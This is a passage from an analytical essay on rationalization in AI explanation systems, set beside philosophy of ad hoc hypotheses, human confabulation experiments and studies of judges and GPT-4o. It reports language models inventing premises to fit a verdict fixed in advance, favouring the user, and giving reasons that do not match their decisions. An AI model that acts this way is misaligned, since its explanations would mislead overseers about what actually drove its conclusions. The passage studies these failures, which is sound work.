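In a further experiment, Quan and colleagues fixed the verdict. To build a collection of explanations, they gave the model the human annotators' label for each of the 311 statements. The solver verified 247 explanations (79%) within four rounds, compared with about 60% after three rounds when the model chose its own verdict. Right verdicts may be easier to prove, in which case a proof would be some evidence that the verdict is right. Or it may just be easier to build a proof when the verdict can't change.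 The extra round may have helped too. For the other 64 statements, the researchers added sentences by hand until the explanations were valid, so every label in the collection ended up with a proof.

### How much the second choice protects against rationalization

The fresh choice in step 5 is a safeguard in some cases. For the statement "I let my kids get ice cream for every meal", the model chose liberty as the norm violated, but its premises were about obesity, tooth decay and malnutrition. The solver didn't accept the explanation. A model given those premises without the word "liberty" might well choose care, and the verdict would then follow from the premises.

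In step 4, before the model reconsiders its verdict, it has to write premises that entail the old one. If it succeeds, the old verdict follows from the enlarged explanation. The model is then likely to change its verdict only if the repair went badly or the premises also support a second norm. So the better a model is at finding missing premises, the less protection the fresh choice gives. GPT-3.5 was often bad at finding them, and a current model would be much better.

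In the prompt for step 4, Quan and colleagues use the statement "I told Coach Smith that he is a joke", with authority as the chosen norm. Care is a reasonable alternative, since it covers emotional harm to a person. But the explanation already describes the coach as a traditional authority figure and the remark as disrespect towards authority, and the model has to add more support for that norm. Leaving out the old verdict when the model chooses again makes little difference, because every sentence it is given supports authority.

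In another example, the statement is "I left from the prison without checking out". The model chose authority, and the first proof failed. It then wrote seven premises, including that leaving a prison without permission is a form of disobedience. The solver accepted the proof, and the system cut the explanation to three sentences. The verdict was authority in every round. The statement doesn't mention permission, and the speaker could be a visitor who forgot to sign out, but the model assumed the speaker had no permission because its verdict required it.

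In later systems by Quan and colleagues, such as Faithful-Refiner, the verdict is fixed. A user who applied one of them to a model's own verdicts would lose even the limited protection that Logic-Explainer provides.

### Repairing premises without a target

A loop can also repair its premises without aiming at a particular verdict. *From Errors to Proofs* (2026) describes a system in which the model only translates a puzzle into formal constraints, and a solver finds the answer. If the constraints have no solution, the system extracts a minimal set of them that can't all hold. The model then compares these with the wording of the puzzle and corrects its translation. The feedback contains no preferred answer, so the model can't write constraints to suit one. The loop still puts some pressure on the model to make the constraints solvable, so if the puzzle itself has no solution, the model might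 drop a constraint that belongs there.

This works because the puzzle includes its own rules. Ana's story doesn't contain the rule that decides her case, so the model has to get it from somewhere else. One option is to write the best explanation for each possible verdict and only then compare them. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* includes a design like this, where one model writes an explanation for every answer choice and another scores the results. No verdict is favored at the start, but the outcome depends heavily on how well the second model can judge explanations.

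Another option is to hide the verdict from whoever writes the premises. One copy of a model could judge Ana while another, which isn't given that judgement, writes what excuses a late return. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) tests a related idea on disputes between the user and someone else. A blinded copy of the model is given an account of "Person D" and "Person Q" that doesn't identify which is the user, and the original model receives the copy's judgement before giving its own.

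This reduced favouritism towards the user much more than simpler measures did, but some remained. The two models tested accepted the blinded judgement in 85% and 79% of cases, and when they departed from it, they still tended to favour the user. They also rarely consulted a blinded copy unprompted, and often gave it too little information when they did. A repair loop would therefore do better to enforce the separation itself, drawing the final verdict from the blinded premises and not letting the first copy overrule it.

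## The ad hoc hypothesis debate and what it says about rescuing premises

Scientists also add premises to protect a claim they want to keep. When the claim is a theory and there is no other reason to accept the new premise, philosophers call the premise an ad hoc hypothesis. Since the 1950s, philosophers have argued about what makes a rescue ad hoc and whether being ad hoc is always a fault. Most of their test cases come from physics and astronomy.

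### Neptune, Vulcan and the contraction hypothesis

In the 1840s Uranus was not moving as Newton's laws predicted. But the laws predict an orbit only together with other assumptions, called auxiliary hypotheses. One was that the solar system had seven planets, with Uranus the farthest from the sun. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams, working independently, kept the laws and dropped that assumption. They proposed that an eighth planet was pulling Uranus off course. Le Verrier worked out where it should be, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune.

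In 1859 Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit didn't fit Newton's laws either, and again proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan. Nobody found it, and Einstein's general theory of relativity eventually explained Mercury's orbit without another planet.

*Ad hocness, accommodation and consilience* (Wilcox, 2023) compares these two cases, which have the same logical structure. Let T be Newton's laws, A the old auxiliary hypotheses and E the observed orbit. In each case, T and A together entail that E is false. Le Verrier replaced A with A′, which includes the new planet, and T and A′ together entail E. A verifier would have accepted the proof in both cases.

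Le Verrier was protecting a premise, Newton's laws, whereas a premise repair loop protects the conclusion. The conclusion of each of his proofs was an orbit that astronomers had measured, so the orbit of Uranus could support the Neptune hypothesis. A disputed verdict can't support a premise in that way.

The Lorentz–FitzGerald contraction is harder to classify. Physicists in the 1880s thought that light travelled through an invisible medium, the ether, and that the earth moved through it at some speed v. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley split a beam of light, sent the halves along two arms at right angles, and compared their return. If each arm has length L and light travels through the ether at speed c, the round trips should take:

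- (2L/c) / (1 − v²/c²) along the direction of motion
- (2L/c) / √(1 − v²/c²) across it

The trip along the direction of motion should take longer, but the experiment showed no such difference. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz independently proposed that bodies moving through the ether shrink in their direction of travel. Shrinking the arm to L√(1 − v²/c²) is exactly enough to make the two times equal.

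Physicists disliked this hypothesis. Schindler (2018), in *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses*, quotes Michelson calling it "rather artificial" and Einstein calling it ad hoc. Lorentz was uneasy too. He suggested that motion through the ether might change the forces between molecules just as it changes electric forces, which could make solid bodies contract, but he admitted he had no real reason to assume this.

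### What makes a rescue ad hoc

Karl Popper held that a hypothesis is ad hoc if nobody can test it independently of the evidence it was meant to explain. Neptune passes, because astronomers could look for it. So does Vulcan, which on this view was a respectable guess that turned out to be false. Popper's main example of a hypothesis that fails was the contraction, but in 1959 Adolf Grünbaum pointed out that it does make a further prediction. If the arms have different lengths, L₁ and L₂, then even with the contraction the two travel times differ by

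2(L₁ − L₂) / (c√(1 − v²/c²))

This difference should change as the earth's speed through the ether changes during the year. Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike looked for such a change in the early 1930s and didn't find it, so the hypothesis was testable and false. Popper conceded the point but maintained that the contraction hypothesis was less testable than Einstein's theory.

Making a hypothesis testable is also too easy. In *Ad Hoc Hypotheses and the Monsters Within*, Votsis (2016) takes the hypothesis that Zeus lights up the sky with thunderbolts when he is angry and adds that objects near the earth's surface fall with an acceleration of about 9.81 m/s². The combined hypothesis has testable consequences beyond lightning, but it explains lightning no better than the original. A repair system that drops unused sentences would remove the claim about falling objects, unless the model had put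 both claims in one sentence.

Popper also thought a good rescue increases a theory's content. Worrall (2003), in *Adhocness and Content-Increase*, sets out Grünbaum's objection to this. The most natural test of greater content is whether the new theory has all the consequences of the old one and more. But astronomy with Neptune no longer entails that there are seven planets, so even this celebrated success fails the test. Worrall thinks a better definition of content could save Popper's idea.

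Imre Lakatos distinguished three senses of "ad hoc". A hypothesis can be ad hoc because it makes no new predictions, because nobody has confirmed the predictions it makes, or because it isn't part of the research programme's plan for developing its theory, which Lakatos called the positive heuristic. The Vulcan hypothesis is ad hoc in the second sense because its predictions were never confirmed. Nobody had confirmed the Neptune hypothesis's predictions before 1846 either, but Schindler, following the philosopher Jarrett Leplin, finds no evidence that astronomers of the time considered that hypothesis ad hoc.

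Confirmation can also come too easily. Suppose a creationist explains away awkward fossils by claiming that God made all fossils to test our faith. Every fossil found later will fit this claim, yet the claim seems just as ad hoc as before. Schindler, who takes the example from Eric Barnes, grants that a critic could demand evidence of a different kind. The positive heuristic requirement avoids this problem, but it is hard to apply outside an organised research programme.

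Leplin proposed five conditions that a hypothesis must meet to be ad hoc:

1. It removes an experimental anomaly, meaning a result that conflicts with the theory.
2. Nothing else justifies it. It has no other evidence, no use beyond that result and no support from other theories.
3. It is tentative, because nobody has sufficient grounds to call it true or false.
4. It is consistent with accepted theory.
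5. The theory it saves is not fundamental enough. The theory has other problems connected with this one, and a satisfactory solution to any of them would help to solve the rest.

Grünbaum criticised this account in 1976. Votsis cites that criticism and also rejects Leplin's assumption that scientists share a single concept of ad hocness. Grünbaum acknowledged that people don't always use the term as a criticism. Schindler objects to condition 5 because it implies that a rescue of a theory with only one problem can never be ad hoc, however weak the rescue is.

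Schindler proposes that a hypothesis meant to rescue a theory is ad hoc when neither that theory nor accepted background knowledge gives a good reason to believe the hypothesis rather than its denial. The theory that supplies the reason must have empirical support, since otherwise people could invent a theory to justify any hypothesis.

For example, Venus never appears more than 47° from the sun. Ptolemy's system put the earth at the centre and had each planet move on a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre travelled around the earth. To keep Venus near the sun, astronomers stipulated that the centre of its epicycle always lay on the line between the earth and the sun. Nothing else in the system explained this. In Copernicus's system, Venus can't appear far from the sun because its orbit lies inside the earth's.

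On Schindler's account, the Neptune hypothesis wasn't ad hoc, because Newton's laws gave a good reason to expect another planet near Uranus, but Lorentz's contraction hypothesis was, because his reasons for it weren't good enough. The account seems to imply that the Vulcan hypothesis wasn't ad hoc either, since the same laws gave a similar reason to expect a planet near Mercury. This makes sense if a hypothesis can be false without being ad hoc, but Wilcox notes that various commentators did call the hypotheses about Mercury's orbit ad hoc.

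Smid (2022) argues in *The Magic of Ad Hoc Solutions* that a hypothesis can be ad hoc even if it can be deduced from a theory. For Smid, a solution is ad hoc if it fails to diagnose the problem or has no good explanation behind it, provided that it is reasonable to ask for such a diagnosis or explanation.

Smid's example starts from the theory that all bread nourishes. In August 1951, at least five people in the French village of Pont-Saint-Esprit died after eating bread. We could amend the theory to "All bread nourishes, except the bread in Pont-Saint-Esprit in August 1951". This removes the conflict but doesn't explain what was wrong with the bread. A better solution is that bread nourishes unless it contains a poison, ergot is a poison, and this bread contained ergot.

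The amendment about Pont-Saint-Esprit is ad hoc even though it is true. People who checked a model's added premises only for factual errors, as some of Quan and colleagues' raters did, would find nothing wrong with it.

Smid acknowledges that the definition doesn't specify when a demand for explanation is reasonable. A chemist may want to know why ergot is poisonous, while a historian of the village may not, so the same solution could be ad hoc for the chemist and acceptable for the historian.

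Hunt (2012), in *On Ad Hoc Hypotheses*, concludes that the term "ad hoc" is unhelpful because it expresses the aesthetic sense of particular scientists. The words scientists use provide some evidence for this. Votsis quotes a list, compiled by the historian Gerald Holton, in which scientists call the ad hoc hypotheses they accept "natural" or "elegant" and those they reject "contrived" or "ugly".

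Schindler replies that when scientists disagree, some of them may be mistaken. If ad hoc hypotheses were as good as any others, scientists could patch every theory to fit every observation and would have little basis for choosing between theories. But Schindler accepts that scientists may use an ad hoc hypothesis when they have nothing better. Max Planck's idea that energy comes in discrete amounts was an ad hoc way to account for black-body radiation, and physicists then worked for decades on a theory that would give good reasons for it. Similarly, a premise that a model has added to complete a proof seems to deserve suspicion but may still be worth keeping.

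### What a rescue costs

Wilcox uses probability theory to describe a trade-off in rescuing a claim. Let h be the claim, e the evidence that threatens it and a the auxiliary hypothesis added to rescue it. Adding a makes the evidence more likely, so P(e | h ∧ a) is greater than P(e | h). But before considering the evidence, h and a together are less probable than h alone, except in special cases such as when a is certain given h.

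McGrew (2014), in *On Not Counting the Cost*, uses probability to explain why an ad hoc rescue of a hypothesis h goes along with a loss of confidence in h. To fit the evidence, h needs an auxiliary hypothesis that was improbable given h, while the denial of h needs no such auxiliary.

Suppose a reader is 80% confident that Ana did wrong, then learns that the owner of the book hasn't complained. The reader believes that an owner whom Ana had wronged would complain unless he was unusually polite, and puts the probability that he is that polite at 10%. If Ana did nothing wrong, the reader puts the probability of no complaint at 90%.

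- The probability that she did wrong and the owner doesn't complain is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08.
- The probability that she did nothing wrong and he doesn't complain is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18.
- Given that he doesn't complain, the probability that she did wrong is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%.

The claim that Ana did wrong and the owner is unusually polite fits his silence perfectly. A reader can adopt it and still reason well by lowering the probability of the verdict to 31%, but staying 80% confident is the mistake McGrew calls "not counting the cost". McGrew therefore distinguishes formal ad hocness (the loss of probability) from argumentative ad hocness (a person's bad reasoning).

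A repair loop with a fixed verdict has no step for weighing evidence against that verdict. Suppose its premises include "People always complain when someone wrongs them". Together with the owner's silence, this contradicts the verdict. The model could remove the contradiction by changing the premise to "People complain when someone wrongs them, unless they are unusually polite". The proof could then go through, but the output would not show that the owner's silence had made the verdict less likely.

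### A general premise and a tailor-made one

These accounts can be compared on two premises from Ana's case:

- **General:** "Breaking a promise is wrong unless it was impossible to keep."
- **Tailor-made:** "Whoever promises to return a book by Friday, nurses a sick brother all weekend and returns it on Monday does wrong."

Most of the accounts concern scientific theories, so they must be adapted somewhat to cover moral premises. The closest thing to an experimental test of a moral premise is to check it against other cases about which people have firm opinions, such as the builder who doesn't turn up or the surgeon who misses lunch to save a life.

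| Account | General premise | Tailor-made premise |
|---|---|---|
| Popper | Not ad hoc, because we can test it on other broken promises | Ad hoc, because it covers almost nobody else |
| Lakatos | It makes new predictions, and some are right | It makes almost no new predictions |
| Leplin | Not ad hoc, because it has other uses | Ad hoc only if the position it saves has other, related problems |
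| Schindler | Not ad hoc if accepted moral views support it | Ad hoc, unless accepted moral views already support it |
| Smid | Not ad hoc, because it identifies what was wrong with the act | Ad hoc, because it doesn't explain why these facts make the act wrong |
| McGrew | May have a high cost | Has almost no cost |
| Hunt | A matter of taste | A matter of taste |

The surgeon is a counterexample to the general premise, but that doesn't make the premise ad hoc on Popper's account. A testable hypothesis can fail its tests, as the Vulcan hypothesis did.

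Schindler and Smid can disagree about whether to accept the tailor-made premise. Someone who believes that breaking a promise is always wrong can deduce the premise from that belief and the definition of promise-breaking. For Schindler, this can be a good reason to accept it. For Smid, the deduction is enough only if it also explains why Ana's act was wrong. Here it arguably does, but the explanation comes from the broader rule, so a reader who saw only the tailor-made premise wouldn't get it.

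The probabilistic account differs more sharply from the others, and it makes the general premise the riskier addition. If Ana did wrong, the tailor-made premise is almost certainly true, because she may be the only person it has ever covered. The general premise could still be false, since there might be other good excuses that don't apply to her.

*Moving Too Fast* leads to a similar result. It counts a hypothesis as ad hoc when scientists accept it in response to disconfirming evidence, even though the core of their theory, the auxiliary hypotheses and the evidence together don't entail it. If we treat the verdict as the core and the facts as the evidence, they entail the bridging conditional, "if these facts hold, then Ana did wrong", but not the general premise.

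Popper's and McGrew's accounts measure different things. A premise that covers only Ana's case is unlikely to be false in some other case, but for the same reason it tells us little about why she did wrong. As the probability bound showed, a search for the safest premise favours the one that explains least, while one for the broadest premise favours rules such as "Returning anything late is wrong", which are easy to write and often false.

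### Whether it matters that the verdict came first

Philosophers of science have long distinguished how someone arrived at a hypothesis (the context of discovery) from what supports it (the context of justification). In a 1915 letter, Lorentz told Einstein that he had thought of the molecular-force explanation only after proposing the contraction. He still believed that it made the contraction look less ad hoc. The explanation was weak because its assumption about the forces was unsupported, and it would have been just as weak if Lorentz had thought of it first.

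On this view, a model that condemns Ana and then finds a rule about promises may still have found a good rule. We should judge the rule by what supports it, regardless of when the model wrote it.

The literature on prediction and accommodation tests this view. In *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, Dellsén (2025) says that a hypothesis accommodates data if someone designed it to fit them, and predicts data if it fits them without such design. A hypothesis can therefore predict data that were already known when it was proposed. Many philosophers credit Einstein's theory with predicting Mercury's orbit for this reason, although astronomers had known for decades that the orbit didn't match Newtonian theory.

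Some philosophers, including John Maynard Keynes, thought that accommodating a result supports a hypothesis as much as predicting it does. Dellsén shows why the opposite extreme, that only predictions count, can't be right. Suppose a hypothesis has correctly predicted a hundred results, and a scientist adjusts it to fit one more. Because the scientist designed the new version to fit all 101 results, it would have no support on this view, while the less accurate original would keep the support of its hundred predictions.

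Many philosophers now take the middle position that accommodation is not a fault in itself but can be a sign of one. Patrick Maher argues that successful predictions suggest that the method used to construct the hypothesis is reliable. Marc Lange argues that they suggest the hypothesis isn't an arbitrary collection of claims. Peter Lipton points out that scientists who already have the data are under pressure to force their theory to fit.

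Suppose a model states a moral rule, and the rule then gives the accepted answer in five new yes-or-no cases. A worthless rule, no better than a coin toss, would have only a 1 in 32 chance of doing this, so the result is good evidence that the rule is better than that. But if the model saw the five accepted answers first and kept rewriting its rule until it matched them, even a worthless rule could match all five every time, and the match would be very little evidence that the rule is any good.

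Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober, whose argument Dellsén summarises, connect accommodation with overfitting. A hypothesis is overfitted when it matches both the real pattern in the data and the data's accidental features. Suppose ten measurements lie close to a straight line, each with a small random error. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass through every point, but it will usually predict an eleventh measurement worse than the straight line would, because it has been fitted to the errors too. A scientist who already has the data can keep adding adjustable numbers until the curve fits, so accommodation carries a greater risk of overfitting than prediction does.

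Moral rules can be overfitted too. "Breaking a promise is wrong, except for surgeons at lunchtime and fathers on Tuesdays" might match every verdict a model has been given and still be useless for the next case. A loop that allows ten rounds of rewriting gives the model ten chances to add such an exception.

Dellsén also argues that accommodation has an advantage. Scientists who have published a prediction may be tempted to falsify data to confirm it, but nobody can falsify data to suit a hypothesis that doesn't exist yet. Premise repair has a similar advantage for the facts the user supplies, which are fixed before the model writes its premises, but not for facts the model adds, such as GPT-3.5's assumption that the person who left the prison had no permission to go.

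Whether the model wrote a premise before or after its verdict therefore matters little to a reader who can judge the premise on its merits, just as someone who can see that a curve has ten adjustable numbers doesn't need to ask how the scientist found it. But an overseer who has to rely on hundreds of premises about tax law or cell biology can't check each one so closely, and has good reason to be cautious because the model wrote them to fit its verdicts.

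All of this concerns whether the premises justify the verdict. Whether they led the model to the verdict is a question about discovery, and there the order matters. A premise that first arose after the verdict can't have led the model to it, however well it supports it. Lorentz didn't pretend that molecular forces had led him to propose the contraction.

### Working backwards in mathematics

Mathematicians sometimes work backwards from a conclusion quite openly. In reverse mathematics, which Harvey Friedman began in the 1970s, logicians take a theorem that mathematicians have already proved and ask which axioms it needs. They start from a base system B that is too weak to prove the theorem, and look for an axiom X that meets two conditions:

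1. B and X together entail the theorem.
2. B and the theorem together entail X.

The second condition shows that, given B, X is no stronger than the theorem requires. One such theorem is the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, which states that every bounded sequence of real numbers has a convergent subsequence. Over the usual base system, it is equivalent to arithmetical comprehension, an axiom about which sets of whole numbers exist.

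A repair loop checks only the first condition. Requiring the second as well wouldn't prevent rationalization, because the bridging conditional is equivalent to the verdict once the facts are given, and so meets both. Reverse mathematics is informative because a handful of general axioms match many theorems from different fields. Nobody presents those axioms as the reason anyone came to believe the theorems, just as nobody presents a new proof of Pythagoras's theorem as the reason people believe it.

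Set theorists have accepted axioms partly because of what they prove. Early set theorists assumed that every description defines a set. Bertrand Russell used the set of all sets that are not members of themselves to show that this assumption leads to a contradiction. The standard axioms avoid the contradiction by restricting which sets exist. Smid reports that several philosophers have called this restriction ad hoc because the axioms don't explain why the paradoxical sets don't exist.

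George Boolos answered with the idea that sets form in stages, each from sets that already exist at earlier stages. This explains why there is no Russell set and supports most of the axioms, but Boolos conceded that it doesn't imply the axiom of replacement. The case for replacement was that it has many desirable consequences and apparently no undesirable ones. Penelope Maddy argues more generally that simplicity, power and apparent freedom from contradiction are enough to justify axioms, so demanding a further explanation is unreasonable.

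A moral premise could gain support in the same way if it gave the right answer in many cases where people are already confident of the answer. The disputed verdict on Ana can't provide much of that support by itself.

### Ad hoc hypotheses as missing premises

Woosuk Park connects this debate to the older one about unstated premises. In *Ad Hoc Hypothesis Generation as Enthymeme Resolution*, Park observes that there seems to be no disciplined way to distinguish ad hoc hypotheses from legitimate auxiliary ones. Park treats inventing an ad hoc hypothesis as a case of completing an enthymeme, an argument with an unstated premise. Newton's laws and the seven known planets don't entail the observed orbit of Uranus, just as the facts about Ana don't entail that she did wrong. In both cases, someone looks for a statement that would make the conclusion follow. Park's book *Abduction in Context* uses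 the idea to show how widespread abduction is across the sciences.

Govier warns that people can too easily add "missing" premises to save an interpretation they already favour, which she calls an ad hoc defence. *Enthymemes* (Paglieri and Woods, 2010) describes a widely held requirement that the added statements must fix whatever made the argument bad. If the argument was bad only because it was invalid, the bridging conditional meets this requirement. Paglieri and Woods themselves put more weight on parsimony than on charity towards the speaker when completing enthymemes. Parsimony would have to mean more than adding the logically weakest premise, since that rule would also select the bridging conditional.

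When an argument seems to lack a premise, Brun and Rott (2013) suggest that the interpreter try to work out what its author believes and evaluate the argument against those beliefs, rather than search for a statement that fills the gap. Their procedure includes rules for recording whether the author accepts or denies the premises and the conclusion.

A repair loop would then need evidence that the model accepts a rule such as "Breaking a promise is wrong unless it was impossible to keep" before adding it to the model's explanation. The model's verdicts on the builder and the surgeon could provide that evidence. If the model excuses the surgeon, who could have kept the promise, the rule doesn't describe how the model judges broken promises in general, even though it completes the proof about Ana.

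## What experiments on human confabulation show

People also explain their verdicts, and their explanations are sometimes sincere but wrong. This is usually hard to prove, because nobody else knows the real cause either. So psychologists arrange for something to influence a choice, ask people why they chose as they did, and check whether they mention it.

### Causes that people didn't mention

Nisbett and Wilson ran the best-known experiment of this kind, described in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In what they presented as a consumer survey, they asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer asked directly whether it could have mattered, virtually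 everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance.

In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions, one of which asked them to name a detergent. Nisbett and Wilson expected the pair "ocean–moon" to make people think of Tide. Across eight such pairs, memorising the words raised the frequency of the expected answer from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. Those statements may well have been true, but they can't explain why students who had memorised the pair said "Tide" more often than students who hadn't.

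Nisbett and Wilson propose that people asked for their reasons pick a cause that seems plausible, much as an outsider would, rather than observing their own thinking. Their answers are right when the real cause is obvious. In one test, students read an upsetting scene from a novel, with or without a description of a messy crib. The description made no difference to how moving they found the scene, yet 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted almost the same pattern.

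The experiments have limits, several of which Nisbett and Wilson point out. They chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Later researchers tried to settle the matter by testing whether people explain their own behaviour better than outsiders do, but the results were inconclusive (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006, *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*).

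More recently, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objected that readers of the stocking experiment confuse a decision process with the causes acting on it. A shopper might accurately report that she compared the knit of the four pairs, without knowing that their order had biased the comparison. This seems a fair defence of the shopper's introspection, but her report is less useful for predicting her next choice, because that requires knowing about the order.

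### Split-brain patients

Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the main connection between the two halves of the brain. After this operation, a picture shown on the left side of a patient's view reaches only the right half of the brain, but the left half usually controls speech.

In a test from the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to the left hemisphere of a patient's brain and a snowy scene to the right. The patient then pointed to related pictures, choosing a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. The left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, had not seen the snow. When asked why he chose those pictures, he said that the claw goes with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

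According to NEJM Clinician's summary, Gazzaniga hypothesises that an "interpreter" in the left frontal cortex tries to make sense of things, even for the wrong reasons. The patient's explanation about the chicken shed closely resembles an added premise, because it was a true statement that the speaking half of the brain produced to connect a claw, a chicken and an unexplained shovel. But few people have had split-brain surgery, and their brains were unusual before it, so we can't assume that healthy people do the same.

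### Choice blindness

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, produced a similar situation in healthy people. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and sometimes asked for reasons. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

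Participants noticed 13% of the swaps at the time, and at most 26% when swaps reported afterwards are included. In the other cases, they typically explained a choice they hadn't made. Some explanations cited a feature that only the substituted face had. For example, someone who had chosen a blonde woman gave dark hair as the reason. A few explanations fitted the original choice instead, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the substituted photograph looked solemn, so traces of the real reason sometimes survived.

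Raters who didn't know which reports followed a swap found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion between those reports and ordinary ones. The 2006 paper repeated the comparison on a new set of 228 ordinary reports and 163 that followed a swap, using software to analyse their vocabulary and meaning, and found very few differences.

The results show that confidence and detail didn't help distinguish true reports from false ones. Johansson and colleagues mention a radical reading, that confabulation is normal and truthful reports need to be argued for. The results don't establish that, since true and false reports can sound alike.

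Choice blindness is the closest human parallel to premise repair, because someone else supplies the verdict and then asks for reasons. The shoppers had chosen the stockings they were explaining, so their reasons could have been at least partly right. A person handed the photograph they rejected never chose it, so nothing they say can be their reason for choosing it. A model that receives "Ana did wrong" from an answer key and writes premises for it is in much the same position.

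The face experiment differs from a repair loop in two ways. Participants could object that this wasn't the face they had picked, and some did, whereas a loop with a fixed verdict has no step for objecting. Also, nobody checked the participants' reasons for gaps or asked for revisions. A repair loop does both up to ten times, so its final explanation should look considerably more complete than the reasons participants gave.

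### Arguing for the opposite moral view

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, extended the method to moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements from 1 to 9. Some people rated general principles and others rated current controversies, such as whether governments should monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism. The researchers then asked them to read three of the statements aloud and explain their ratings. By then, a hidden slip of paper had reversed the wording of two of the three.

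If the survey had been about Ana, a participant might have rated the statement "Ana did wrong" 2, meaning strong disagreement. When the participant turned back the page, the 2 would be beside "Ana did nothing wrong", and the participant would seem to have condemned her.

Participants corrected just under half of the reversals, and 69% accepted at least one. Three raters who didn't know the original positions judged the recorded explanations, and all three agreed that 53% of participants had argued clearly for the opposite of their own view at least once. Even among ratings at the ends of the scale, participants missed 31% of the reversals, and those who described their moral convictions as strong were no better at noticing them than others.

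The participants may have had no real opinion to begin with, though Hall and colleagues are reluctant to say this about half the Swedish population on the most prominent moral issues of the day. Their results also challenge the popular theory that moral verdicts come from gut feelings and reasons come later, because the reversed statements should have felt wrong to participants with strong gut feelings. Whichever explanation is right, a participant's argument for monitoring e-mail can't have led them to oppose it a few minutes earlier.

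### How far choice blindness generalises

Most people care little about choosing between photographs of strangers, and they may not remember such choices well. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that researchers have replicated the choice blindness effect in a variety of domains, though many questions remain. In the moral survey, people were more likely to notice a reversal the more strongly they had agreed or disagreed with the statement. Politically active participants also noticed more reversals when the statements concerned current issues than when they were abstract.

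The presence of an experimenter may matter too. *Magic on the Menu*, a review of magic in food and drink, describes the effect as stronger with a live experimenter than on a computer screen. Johansson and colleagues' computer versions of the face experiment roughly fit this, with participants noticing 32% and 37% of swaps. People may be reluctant to contradict someone standing in front of them, but politeness can't be the whole explanation. Of the participants in the main experiment who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would have noticed such a swap, and many were astonished to learn of it.

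People may also rely on the wrong cue to tell which choice was theirs. In *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), participants confidently rejected the outcome they wanted when they had reached it through an incorrect movement. This suggests that people sometimes miss a swap because they keep track of their hand instead of the face. Missing a swap makes a false account of one's reasons possible, but isn't itself such an account.

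People may also be able to give better reasons with help than they give in answer to a quick "why?" Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the face experiment in 2013, with an expert interviewer guiding some participants through a description of how they had chosen. Those participants noticed 80% of the swaps. Nisbett and Wilson had already said that their own results didn't rule out accurate reports under special conditions.

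### What judges write and what moves them

Judges are trained to give reasons and have time to write them down. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave US federal judges 55 minutes to rule on a real appeal from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A military leader had supplied an army that committed atrocities, and the judges had to decide whether the law required his help to be "specifically directed" at the crimes.

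The researchers gave half the judges a precedent that favoured upholding the conviction and the other half one that favoured overturning it. Separately, they described the defendant either as a man who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or as one who showed no remorse and mocked the tribunal. His later attitude was supposed to be legally irrelevant.

The precedent had no detectable effect on the decisions. Judges upheld the unsympathetic defendant's conviction at a rate 45 percentage points higher than the other defendant's. Yet in their written reasons, they discussed the precedent and other legal and policy matters, but never the defendant's character.

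In *Can law students replace judges in experiments of judicial decision making* (2024), Spamann and Klöhn gave the same case to 91 law students, who followed the precedent and weren't noticeably affected by sympathy. In *Judge AI* (2026), Posner and Saran gave the case to GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and collected 100 decisions, 25 for each combination of precedent and defendant. The model worked from summaries of the trial judgment and precedent because the full texts were too long for it. The table combines results from these studies.

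| | 31 judges | 91 students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the precedent affect decisions? | Not detectably | Yes | Yes |
| Did sympathy affect decisions? | Yes | Not detectably | Not detectably |
| Reasons that mention precedent | 61% | 63% | 99% |
| Reasons that mention the statute | 34% | 46% | 76% |
| Reasons that mention policy | 16% | 63% | 0% |
| Reasons that mention sympathy | 0% | 0% | 0% |

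The judges and the students mentioned precedent about equally often, although it detectably affected only the students' decisions. Counting these mentions would therefore not have revealed which group followed precedent.

This experiment doesn't show that the judges were confabulating, because they may not have been sincere. Some may have known that the defendant's remorse had swayed them and left it out of their explanations because they were legally required to ignore it. Posner and Saran also note that a judge might have taken remorse as a sign that the defendant lacked criminal intent, which would be legally relevant.

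The sympathy effect is also less certain than a 45-point gap suggests. It came from only 31 judges, and a preregistered experiment, *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022), found no sign of such an effect among 61 federal judges who decided a car accident case. If sympathy had no real effect in the war crimes case either, the judges were right not to mention it. The finding that precedent has little influence has held up better. *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann and colleagues, 2021) tested 299 judges from seven countries on an international criminal appeal. It barely detected an effect of precedent, and estimated that effect to be smaller than the effect of irrelevant facts about the defendant.

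### When GPT's reasons and decisions came apart

In the basic experiment, GPT's reasons matched its decisions better than the judges' did. When the precedent supported conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, GPT upheld the conviction every time and cited the law, while the judges upheld it only 40% of the time. But Posner and Saran also tried other prompts, and in three cases GPT's reasons did not match its decisions.

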